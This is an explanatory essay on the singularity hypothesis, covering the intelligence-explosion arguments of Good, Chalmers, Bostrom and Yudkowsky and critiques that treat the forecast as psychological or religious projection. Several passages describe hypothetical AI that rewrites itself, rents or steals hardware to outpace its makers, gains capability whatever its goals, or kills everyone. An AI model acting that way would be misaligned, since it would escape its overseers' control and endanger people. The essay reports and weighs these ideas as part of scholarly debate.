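# The singularity hypothesis as human projection: the critiques and the replies

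## What the singularity hypothesis says, and what it means to call it a projection

The singularity hypothesis is the forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) capable of improving itself will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate. Its defenders expect this growth to end in a break in human history, after which the fate of people will depend largely on the machines. Mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued for versions of the forecast since the 1960s. Some critics call the singularity a projection, meaning that they think the forecasters are describing their own hope of escaping death, their high opinion of intelligence, or their own motives.

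### The parts of the hypothesis

Writers have used the word "singularity" for many different things, and a critic can easily refute a version that nobody holds. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who rejects the hypothesis, uses a definition with three parts: a specified quantity, the claim that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and the claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Thorstad credits the definition to Eden, Moor and colleagues in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection of essays for and against. But Eden and colleagues list only acceleration and discontinuity as conditions and leave the quantity open. The writers they survey measured computing power per dollar, economic output and even the density of energy flow. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) later added superintelligence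 as a separate condition.

In the version relevant here, the quantity is the general intelligence of machines, meaning their ability across all intellectual work, not just at one task such as chess. It grows through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, round after round, with or without human help.

The break is harder to define. Thorstad reports that two defenders, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, set their minimum at a hundred to a thousand times the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine that is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Such machines might copy human minds into digital form if things went well, or make humanity extinct or irrelevant if things went badly. The meaning of "a thousand times as intelligent" is unclear. Thorstad grants the notion of general intelligence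 for the sake of argument, but he wants clarification when someone claims that machine intelligence has grown thirty-three-million-fold in fifty years.

### Four authors and four claims

The idea has older roots, but much of the modern discussion draws on four works. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, often dated to 1965, argued that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, helped popularise the name "singularity" and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), brought the idea to a wide readership, dated the event to 2045 and expected humans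 to merge with their machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), argued that the rise past the human level would very probably take between minutes and years, and examined how it could end in disaster.

These authors did not all mean the same thing. According to LessWrong's entry on the term, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorts them into three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), a horizon past which nobody can predict (Vinge), and the intelligence explosion (Good). Readers who conflate the schools also tend to conflate four claims that can be true or false separately.

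Human-level AI is a machine that can do roughly the intellectual work that a person can do. Most of these authors start with it, but all of them go on to describe something beyond it. In a set of questions and answers about his book, Kurzweil describes machines that match and then pass human intelligence. Asked whether that is the Singularity, he replies that it is "just the precursor".

A superintelligence is a machine far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The definition doesn't specify how such a machine would be developed. Human engineers might build one in small steps over a century, without an intelligence explosion.

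An intelligence explosion is accelerating growth in machine intelligence, in which each machine designs a better one. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe it as a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. A person can expect human-level AI within a few decades and still think an explosion unlikely, so surveys of when researchers expect machines to match people do not measure belief in the explosion.

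A mathematical singularity is a point at which a formula stops giving a finite value, as 1 divided by *x* does when *x* reaches zero. The singularity hypothesis doesn't require intelligence to become infinite. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book, Kurzweil writes that growth rates will stay finite and will only look vertical to people without enhancements. Eden and colleagues think the name owes more to black holes than to mathematics. A black hole has an event horizon, a boundary past which an outside observer can see nothing, and the comparison suits authors who care most about the limits of prediction. Vinge quotes Stanislaw Ulam's recollection that his colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann, had spoken of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas Vinge himself considered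 superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

Eden also points out that writers on the singularity mean different things by "superintelligence". Some expect it to be a machine, and they often fear it. Others expect it to be us or our descendants, after a merger of biology with technology that ends disease and ageing, and they mostly look forward to it. A critic who finds a longing for immortality in the second group still has to show separately that the first group is projecting.

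### How fast "accelerating" is

Most of the technical dispute is about the kind of growth the hypothesis needs. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and reaches 2 a year later. Three simple rules fit those two readings equally well but soon give different values.

| Years elapsed | Linear: adds 1 every year | Exponential: doubles every year | Hyperbolic: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
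| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 1.75 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | the formula has already failed |

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor, so its percentage rate is constant. Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with lily pads that cover less than one per cent of a lake. The owner sees nothing to worry about and goes on holiday, and seven doublings later (a 128-fold increase) the pads cover the whole lake. A quantity that grows exponentially gets very large, but it is still finite at every date.

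Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Its percentage rate rises as the quantity rises. In the table, the doublings take a year, then six months, then three months, and these intervals add up to two years, so the formula passes every finite number before the second year ends. A rising percentage rate is not always enough to produce this result. Kurzweil often claims "double" exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially, and that formula still gives a finite value at every date. No real machine could follow a hyperbola to its end, so actual growth must depart from the formula before the date at which it reaches infinity.

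Thorstad explains that exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, since each year adds more than the last, but is steady in relative terms. It can also be slow, taking almost 350 years to produce a thousandfold rise at 2 per cent a year. With a doubling every two years, the same rise takes twenty years, which is fast by ordinary standards but still leaves people a good deal of time to react. Thorstad says this is why most authors have had something faster in mind. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings, so the remaining nine or so take only 10.4 months in total.

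Growth of any of these kinds can also stop. Many things grow quickly and then level off, following an S-shaped, or logistic, curve. The early part of such a curve looks much like an exponential, and someone observing only that part may be unable to tell the two apart.

### Two meanings of "projection"

Forecasters use the word differently, to mean a curve extended past the last data point. Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, is a projection in this sense. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which reconstructs his reasoning, finds that the date rests largely on extending the trend in computer hardware, together with a guess about how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society.

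Such projections can go badly wrong. Thorstad recalls that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to the growth of world population and found that it reached infinity in 2026. The fit had some basis, since population had been growing at an increasing rate and went from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. But growth slowed, and a 2019 United Nations projection has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. The conditions behind the curve changed, and that is enough to explain the mistake without a theory about what von Foerster hoped or feared.

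The critics in this debate use "projection" in the psychological sense, in which a person mistakenly attributes to something outside himself what belongs to him. This overlaps with anthropomorphism, which means describing a non-human thing as if it had a human mind. Projection is narrower in one way, because the critic traces the description to the particular people who give it.

The same forecast can be a projection in both senses. Kurzweil extends a line on a graph to 2045, and his critics ask why he predicts what he does for that year. The two criticisms need different evidence. Anyone can check an extended curve against later data, but to show that a hope or a fear produced a forecast, a critic has to know something about the forecaster.

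### Wishes, abilities and motives

Different critics accuse the forecasters of projecting different things. Some say the forecasters project their wishes, and Kurzweil is the plainest example. He writes in his opening chapter that after the Singularity "our mortality will be in our own hands" and people will be able to live as long as they want. A critic will notice that a man who does not want to die would want this to be true.

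The charge of projection fits some authors better than others. Vinge imagines a world full of benevolent gods and says he might wish to become one. But he also thinks humanity may go extinct, and he admits that he would sometimes feel more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away. A critic who attributes his forecast to his desires would also have to explain his dread, though perhaps dread can be a source of projection too. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether concern about the singularity is only a story about fictional machines that grows out of human fears, but he does not settle the question.

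Other critics say that the forecasters project the ability they prize in themselves. People who write about superintelligence have usually done well by being clever, and these critics suspect them of assuming that enough cleverness can achieve anything. A chess champion who expected machines to rule the world because they play chess so well would be making a similar error, but the critics think the error is harder to see when the ability is intelligence. Müller provides some support for this criticism. He notes that AI researchers set out to build a feature central to how humans see themselves, and that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to treat intelligence as one-dimensional without discussing it at length. This is a gap in the argument, but it is not yet evidence of vanity, and Müller does not present it as such.

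On motives, critics say that forecasters expect machines to want what people want, such as power or freedom. Vinge openly reasons from the human case, asking readers to guess how superhuman beings might treat humanity by thinking of how humans treat animals. Eden replies that nearly all serious authors reject the spontaneously hostile machine as anthropomorphic and worry instead about an indifferent one that harms people while pursuing something else. That is a good answer to anyone who mistakes the plot of *The Terminator* for the hypothesis. It is less clear that it answers a critic who sees a human drive, such as self-preservation, in the indifferent machine too.

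These charges do not all threaten the same part of the hypothesis. Someone who gives up every claim about machine motives can still expect an intelligence explosion, and only has to reconsider what comes after it. The charge about ability is more fundamental, because if there is no single quantity called intelligence, there may be nothing to accelerate. The charge about wishes is about why people believe in the quantity, the growth and the break, and does not contradict any of them. People disagree about whether it should weaken that belief.

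Many critics make no psychological claim. Eden and colleagues put both sorts in the part of their collection headed "Skepticism", which includes essays on faith and immortality as well as one by Theodore Modis, who argues that technological progress always levels off after a spell of apparent acceleration. Thorstad, like Modis, makes no psychological claim. He is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come close to the human level, and nearly all his doubts are about the growth. He thinks that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial, though he allows that others may disagree. He asks for a reason to expect very fast growth to continue while intelligence increases by many orders of magnitude, and a defender would not provide one by proving that he has no fear of death and a modest opinion of his own mind.

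## The case for an intelligence explosion

Defenders do offer a reason to expect growth of this kind, and most versions of it go back to one paragraph by Good. Spelled out, his inference runs like this:

1. People build an "ultraintelligent" machine, one better than any person at all intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine is better at it than any person.
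3. It can therefore design a better machine than people can. People designed it, so it can design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine is a better designer again, so it can do the same, and so can each of its successors.

The first three steps yield one improvement. The explosion comes from the fourth, which needs an assumption Good left out. Each new machine must be able to design a better one, by a similar margin and at least as fast as before. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considers a series of gains of 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5 and so on. The improvements never end, but no machine is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. The inference also fails if the rounds slow down too much. If every gain were 10 per cent but took twice as long as the one before, and the first took a year, the tenth would take 512 years.

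Good (1962) had already written a more concrete version in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He guessed that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but a small percentage more would then buy "the baby Newton and better". People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed the date would be 1978. He also recognised that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, because a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as a business or a country can be too large. He thought this unlikely, and suggested more mundane reasons why people are not cleverer, such as the size of head that a human body can carry, which would not limit a machine.

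### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers wanted opponents to have to say which step they reject, so he turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument. By AI he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, by AI+ one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and by AI++ a superintelligence, which is to us as we are to mice. The premises are:

- There will be AI before long.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
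- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, an energy shortage, a ban or unwillingness.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He avoids the debate about machine consciousness by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone.

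Whether the second premise holds depends on how people first build AI. Some methods of making a human-level mind can't be improved to make a more intelligent one. Chalmers gives reproduction as an example, since getting better at it would not produce geniuses. Copying a brain into software may be another, since a more accurate copy of a person would be no more intelligent than the original. But programmers can nearly always improve a program, and researchers can nearly always improve a learning algorithm, so he thinks AI produced in those ways would soon lead to AI+.

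The third premise contains Good's inference. Call the first AI+ AI₁ and its designers AI₀, and let δ be the ratio of its intelligence to theirs. Assume that a system δ times as intelligent as its designer can create something δ times as intelligent as anything its designer could create. AI₁ can then create AI₂, AI₂ can create AI₃, and so on, by induction, for every later generation. If δ is 1.1, the forty-ninth generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designers. The induction doesn't establish how long this takes. Chalmers gets "soon after" from a separate assumption, that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than ours.

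The induction assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good's fourth step leaves this assumption out. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases will reach a limit. In a second paper called *The Singularity*, which replied to 26 commentaries, Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series because every step has to be at least δ. This is logically correct, but it leaves open whether steps of that size are possible. Chalmers agrees that the thesis may decide the matter, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on it.

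He offers little direct evidence for the thesis. He points out that a fairly small difference in design ability, say between Alan Turing and an average person, can be the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. But the machines Turing designed were not better designers than Turing. The example suggests that a little more ability can produce much better products, but it doesn't show that those products will be better at designing their own successors.

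A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences proposed a useful test of the argument. Suppose we taught someone to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so this "superteacher" could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen, and Chalmers suggests two reasons why it wouldn't. A teacher who is 10 per cent better may not turn out pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain would bring diminishing returns. A defender of Good's argument therefore has to explain why AI design is different. The natural answer is that a teacher has to work with the brains pupils already have, whereas an AI designer can change anything about the next system.

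Chalmers also shows that the argument can work with weaker premises. The proportionality thesis only needs to hold within some class of systems and for enough generations. The argument can also start from any ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, instead of a single quantity called intelligence, provided that other abilities we care about rise with it. A defender can therefore respond to the criticism that forecasters overrate intelligence by talking about programming instead. But the defender then has to explain which other abilities rise with programming, since a machine could become an extremely good programmer and remain no better than we are at ending wars.

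He sorts the possible obstacles into three kinds. Structural obstacles include a ceiling near the human level, our failure to get the process started, and diminishing returns, which he considers the most serious of these. Correlation obstacles would leave us with a spectacular programmer that lacked matching gains in other abilities. Manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, would keep the capacity to build better systems from being used. He thinks the likeliest of these are motivational, since people or machines may simply choose not to build the next system. Even if the algorithms hit a limit, he argues, faster and more numerous systems could still surpass us. A system that achieved in one second what the Manhattan Project's scientists achieved in five years would be far beyond us even if its reasoning were no better than theirs.

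### What thinking earns when it is reinvested

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expresses the same dispute as a ratio, with the growth rate of a system's intelligence equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is how much effort the next improvement requires. While people do the work, the effort grows only as fast as they can hire and fund researchers. Once the system does most of the work, the effort rises with the system's intelligence.

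The outcome then depends on recalcitrance. If it stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and growth is linear. If it falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential. Bostrom's eighteen-month model, described earlier, is one way to specify the two terms. The ratio is a neat way to relate them, but it can't be used to predict how hard the next improvement will be.

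Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tries to find evidence on that point. He asks what return an agent gets from reinvesting cognitive work in cognition, by building larger, faster or better-designed minds that then do more cognitive work. He explains the idea with the first nuclear reactor. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago gradually pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. As long as each neutron led on average to fewer than one new neutron, the neutron level rose after each pull and then settled. When that average, *k*, reached 1.0006, the level began doubling every two minutes. The doubling was that slow only because a few neutrons arrive late. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he intends no argument by analogy, but the example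 shows that both the size of the return and the delay before it arrives matter.

Yudkowsky then describes three positions. With *k* below 1 there is an "intelligence fizzle", in which exponentially more effort yields only linear gains and a million copies of John von Neumann get little more done than one. With *k* slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy while people still have some time to react, which is roughly the position he attributes to the economist Robin Hanson. With *k* well above 1 and short delays, an AI rewrites its own software, rents or steals more hardware, and quickly surpasses its makers. Yudkowsky defends the last position.

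Yudkowsky's main evidence is the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so later improvements do not seem to have become drastically harder. He also points to brain size. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If better neural algorithms had brought sharply diminishing returns, our ancestors should have evolved smaller brains that did the same work with less energy. Instead our brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so extra thinking must have remained beneficial. Evolution made these improvements through blind mutation, without help from the brains it was improving, and Yudkowsky expects a mind that redesigns itself to do better.

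This is suggestive but far from a measurement. Yudkowsky calls his comparison of intervals incredibly oversimplified and accepts that the difficulty evolution faced almost certainly differs from the difficulty engineers face. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, so the returns on brain size may have levelled off. He also lists counterevidence. In chess, exponentially more computing power produces only a linear rise in playing strength if the program stays the same. The number of scientific papers grows exponentially, but he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970.

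Yudkowsky doesn't think these cases cancel out, because they are about different kinds of investment. Human scientists have never been able to use their discoveries to build themselves bigger or faster brains. All of agriculture, science and computing came from brains of essentially the same design, and he expects the curve to bend upwards when that restriction goes. Hanson complains that quantities like "difficulty" and "cognitive return" are easy to invent and that nobody has tested them on familiar cases. Yudkowsky admits that his model makes only vague, qualitative predictions. That seems a fair description of the whole case for a high *k*, given the evidence he had in 2013.

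### Kurzweil's argument is a different one

Readers often learn about the singularity from Kurzweil, who argues from history. According to his law of accelerating returns, evolution, first in biology and then in technology, uses the products of each stage to create the next, as when engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's chips, so progress grows exponentially. He argues that any single technology levels off, but a new one takes over. In computing, he traces one continuous curve through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He extends the curve past the computing power of the human brain and expects machine intelligence to follow.

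Good's inference concerns what a machine could do once it was better than we are at design, so it doesn't depend on the curve of past technological progress. It would still apply to an AI that improved its own software even if chips stopped improving. The curve could also continue for decades with people doing all the designing. Chalmers considers hardware trends a poor guide to when AI will arrive, because he thinks the bottleneck is finding the right algorithms. The Singularity Institute, the research organisation where Yudkowsky worked, likewise suspected that AI was mainly a software problem.

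The two arguments can even give conflicting forecasts. Yudkowsky recalls asking Kurzweil why his graph showed Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, continuing at its old pace after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence was exactly what would keep Moore's Law going, and seemed to suggest that chips might get harder to improve as fast as the designers got cleverer. Yudkowsky thinks this has the causes backwards. Suppose human engineers double computing speed every 18 months. If the engineers themselves run on computers, each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so growth becomes hyperbolic and reaches infinity after 36 months. He doesn't believe the figure, only the direction. (It was an off-the-cuff exchange, dated to 2001, and Yudkowsky allows that Kurzweil may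 have changed his mind since.)

A critic who exposes Kurzweil's curve as wishful has therefore left Good's inference where it was.

### Why defenders think the projection charge misses them

Chalmers's premises and the steps of Good's inference don't mention human hopes or fears. Yudkowsky goes further and recommends setting aside the machine's preferences at first, to work out how fast an agent could improve if it tried as hard as it could. He treats whether the answer is good or bad news as a separate question. He says high returns on thinking would make the outcome depend more on what people do beforehand, for better or worse.

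Yudkowsky and his colleagues had also warned against anthropomorphism for years before most of their critics accused them of it. For example, the Singularity Institute dismissed as science fiction the idea of AIs that develop "primate-like resentment" of their low status.

The other warning, which Yudkowsky developed in a 2008 essay on AI and global risk, concerns scale. He argued that a village idiot and Einstein, whom people tend to place at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, are almost the same point on any scale that covers possible minds in general, because they have nearly the same brain. He placed chimpanzees and mice well below them and left a great deal of room above. If the human range is that narrow, a steadily improving machine would seem to do little for years and then go quickly from dull to brilliant. Good assumed something similar when he put the price of a baby Newton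 only slightly above that of a baby. On this view, sceptics are the ones projecting when they expect machines to slow down and linger at about our own level. A critic can answer that Yudkowsky still ranks mice, people and machines along one line, which some critics object to.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised the related worry that any measure of intelligence we devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something we care about, so an explosion in it would matter enormously. A defender can therefore accept that the measure is human-centred and still expect machines to exceed the human range on it.

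The argument does depend on motives at one point, because a machine that can design its successor may not want to. Good wrote in 1962 that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one, and proposed letting it improve itself instead. Chalmers admits that AI+ systems might see no advantage in creating successors, and that describing machines as having goals "may be a sort of anthropomorphism". Yudkowsky answers that most possible goals would give an agent a reason to become more capable, whatever else it wanted. Critics suspect that he is describing human ambition, and his answer falls outside the immunity to this charge that defenders claim, which covers only what machines could do. But as long as people direct the research, human ambition is enough to drive it.

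### Where a critic can attack

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replies to six objections from the AI researcher Toby Walsh. Yampolskiy thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than Walsh does. Their exchange helps identify the premises the argument depends on, none of which is about the psychology of the forecasters.

- *Machines can become as good at AI research as the people who built them.* Good gets this by definition, since his machine is better at everything, so the burden falls on whether anyone can build it. Human-level ability may also be too little to start the process. Yampolskiy points out that people already have access to their own source code, in their DNA, and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence.

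- *Some ability exists that we can compare across very different minds and that helps to increase itself.* A critic can deny that intelligence is such an ability, but would then have to deny it of programming and similar skills as well.

- *There is a lot of room above the human level.* Chalmers says it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the maximum. Yudkowsky notes that signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. A critic needs a reason to think that the useful part of the range ends near us anyway.

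- *A gain in ability brings a comparable gain in the next design.* Walsh objects that being able to do a task is different from being able to improve one's ability to do it, and Yampolskiy considers this probably the strongest of the six objections. Walsh also expects diminishing returns. Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on does. The mathematics is right, but it is little comfort to anyone who expects an explosion, since that series takes 12,367 terms to get past 10.

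- *The rounds do not get longer.* Faster thinking helps only if thinking is what holds up the work. Experiments, chip factories and the rising difficulty of research could all stretch the rounds out, and Thorstad makes much of the last of these.

- *The other abilities come along.* A self-improving programmer changes history only if it also becomes better at science, persuasion, war or something else that matters outside a computer.

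- *Somebody uses the capacity.* People might ban the next machine, or the latest machine might decline to build it. Chalmers thought this the likeliest way for the argument to fail, although he found it far from obvious that anyone would stop.

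## The singularity as a religious hope and a wish to escape death

Critics who call the singularity a religion leave those premises aside. Most of them compare the forecast with Christian beliefs about God, the end of the world and life after death. The comparison draws a good deal on the German philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach's theory of how people come to believe in God, which he published in *The Essence of Christianity* in 1841.

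### How Feuerbach thought people make a god

Feuerbach started from the idea that an animal is aware of itself only as an individual, whereas a person can also think about humanity in general (Stewart, 2021, *Feuerbach's Conception of Theology or Philosophy of Religion as Anthropology*). Each person knows a few things, gets their way some of the time and loves a few people, but can also think about knowing, willing and loving as such. These have no obvious limit, because there is always something else to know, choose or love.

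People then join these unlimited powers in one being and forget where they got them. They revere this being as someone else and depend on it, although it has only human qualities with the limits taken off. (Feuerbach's German verb means "to make into an object", and "projection" is a looser name for the same idea.)

Feuerbach's evidence includes the way gods vary with what their worshippers admire. Homer's Greeks admired physical strength, so Zeus is the strongest of the gods, and the ancient Germans admired warriors, so their supreme god was Odin, the god of war. He also thought that this kind of belief harms believers, because they give their best qualities to God and then see themselves as weak and worthless.

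### How well superintelligence fits

The match is closest for knowledge. A single person can read only a tiny part of what people have written, while a superintelligence is supposed to have all of it at once and to reason about it better than anyone. This very nearly fits Feuerbach's description of God as human ability without the limits of the individual. Kurzweil himself makes the comparison. In a passage quoted in the philosopher Patrick Hopkins' Metanexus essay *Toward a Transhumanist Theology*, he lists knowledge, creativity and love among the things that evolution increases, and says that evolution "moves inexorably toward this conception of God", though it never quite arrives.

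The hoped-for superintelligence also resembles God in its power, up to a point. Horgan (2025), in *The Singularity Cult*, reports a clip in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says that climate change will not be particularly hard to address once we have a really powerful superintelligence. Horgan, a science journalist, objects that AI needs vast server farms, whose use of energy and water makes the problem worse. This need for physical resources also distinguishes a superintelligence from God, who can act without them.

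Authors differ on whether the singularity would bring rescue, as religion promises. Kurzweil hopes to be saved from death, but Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would by default kill everyone. Religious judgement has hardly any parallel, since Kurzweil's future has no last judgement and an indifferent machine would not sort the good from the wicked. The closest is "Roko's basilisk", a 2010 thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. It appeared on LessWrong, where Yudkowsky banned discussion of it for years.

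In the last step of Feuerbach's account, people forget that they made the god and lower themselves before it. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier similarly argues in *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010) that people degrade themselves to make machines look clever. If you can't tell a program's conversation from a person's, the program may have become more intelligent, or you may have lowered your standards. In a *New York Times* essay of the same year, he called the belief in a coming superintelligence a new religion, expressed through engineering. Lanier's point about standards is a good one, but it's hard to apply to tasks with a definite answer, such as proving a theorem or finding a flaw in code, because the program's success doesn't depend on the user's standards.

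Engineers also haven't forgotten where the machine comes from, since they are trying to build it. Hopkins adds that believers in human enhancement project their ideals onto a future self, not onto an Other. In Kurzweil's version, people merge with the machines, so they would become the god and have no reason to worship it. Feuerbach's God is also good as well as wise, while Bostrom argues that a machine could be extremely intelligent and care about nothing that people value. A follower of Feuerbach can reply to this last point that each people deifies what it admires most, as with Zeus and Odin, and that programmers admire intelligence.

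The theory has a more general weakness. Stewart reports that Feuerbach thought all our perceptions of the world reflect our own nature. If that is right, a belief in superintelligence reflects the believer, but so does a belief in planets. The theory was most persuasive about God because no one can perceive God, whereas people could perceive a superintelligent machine if somebody built one.

### The historical evidence

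Historians and scholars of religion have tried to show that the likeness is not a coincidence. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argues that Western technology has been a religious project for about a thousand years. He begins in the ninth century with the philosopher John Scotus Erigena, who thought the useful arts could help recover the perfection that Adam had lost. Noble follows the idea through monks, millenarian prophets and Francis Bacon, who wrote that the arts and sciences could partly restore humanity's lost dominion over nature. He ends with nuclear weapons, space flight, genetic engineering and AI, and finds researchers in all four fields using the language of transcendence.

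This is good evidence about motives, and it should unsettle readers who think of technology as the opposite of religion. But it is very weak evidence against a forecast. Noble shows that many of the people who built American rockets were devout, and their faith did not stop the rockets from reaching the Moon.

Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, makes a more specific comparison between early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world and popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. He finds three elements in both: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so that they can live there in purified bodies. Kurzweil and Moravec describe biological life as slow and limited, expect a world run by intelligent machines, and propose to live in it as software. Geraci and Robinson name the religious texts behind the comparison,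 which include 2 Baruch, 4 Ezra, 1 Corinthians and Revelation. They add a fourth element, a division of the universe into mind and body that reappears as software and hardware.

*Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypse*, published by CenSAMM, a centre for the study of apocalyptic movements, describes ideas like the singularity as functionally absent from India in the late twentieth and early twenty-first centuries. India had a great many programmers by then, so ignorance of computers can't explain the absence. If the progress of computers were enough to lead people to the forecast, it should have been about as common in India as in other places where people know computers well. This seems to me the best evidence that culture affects who accepts the forecast, though it concerns a few decades in one country, and the same source says that such ideas are now gaining adherents there.

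It is less clear how much of this is specifically Christian. Hughes, a sociologist sympathetic to human enhancement, finds the wish to escape human limits in the earliest recorded cultures, citing Gilgamesh, the Mesopotamian king who seeks immortality and fails. If the wish is that old, Kurzweil need not have got it from the Book of Revelation. Sherbert (2024), in *Transhumanism*, nevertheless regards the movement for human enhancement as Christianity surviving without its explicit religious character. Sherbert says the dissertation does not address whether the predictions are feasible. Much of this scholarship doesn't address that either, and people who cite it as a refutation tend not to mention this.

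### Kurzweil and his father

Kurzweil is the clearest case of a personal hope behind a forecast. His father, Fredric, a conductor and composer, died of heart disease in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. Kurzweil has kept his father's letters, music, photographs and bills, and has said for years that he wants a future AI to recreate his father from these records, DNA, and the memories of people who knew him. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he describes a first attempt, a chatbot that answered questions using sentences his father had written.

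Kurzweil takes large numbers of supplements to prolong his life and has arranged for a company to freeze his body if he dies. He mostly relies on reaching what he calls longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds more than a year to a person's remaining life expectancy every year. Someone with 20 years left who loses one to ageing and gains 1.1 from new treatments would have 20.1 years left at the end of the year. If this continued, they would never run out of years, accidents aside. Kurzweil expects the most diligent people to reach this point around 2030, when he will be 82. Critics often remark that such dates tend to fall within the forecaster's own lifetime.

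Metzinger (2017), in *Silicon Valley is selling an ancient dream of immortality*, sees the same hope in the companies. People are the only animals to have understood that they will die, he writes, and Google's co-founder Larry Page launched the company Calico in 2013 to help them live longer. In a passage that Hopkins quotes, Feuerbach allowed that science was getting better at prolonging life but thought it would never attain immortality, which he called a "boundless wish" best left to religion. Hopkins replies that technology may be able to fulfil that wish. Their disagreement is about medicine and computing, so understanding Kurzweil's grief won't settle it.

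The philosopher Diane Proudfoot asks in *Software Immortals* (2012) whether the recreated man would be Kurzweil's father. If a company scanned a man's brain and made two software copies of him, they couldn't both be him, since they are two and he is one, and neither would have the better claim. A single copy would stand in the same relation to him as each of the two did, so it wouldn't be him either. Some philosophers, following Derek Parfit, reply that being replaced by such a copy is about as good as ordinary survival. But that copy would come from a brain scan, which would record far more than a box of letters does. Kurzweil has conceded that people may deny that the replica is his father, but he argues that it could be more like his father than his father himself would be had he lived. That likeness might well comfort a son even though it wouldn't bring his father back to life.

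The part of Kurzweil's forecast that best fits the charge of wishful thinking also has the weakest argument behind it. His father's early death has no bearing on how likely his claims about the growth of machine intelligence are to be true. Kurzweil also denies that he was looking for a substitute for religion. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he says that he began studying technological trends to time his inventions. A critic need not accept his account of his own motives, but it is at least as direct as the evidence on the other side.

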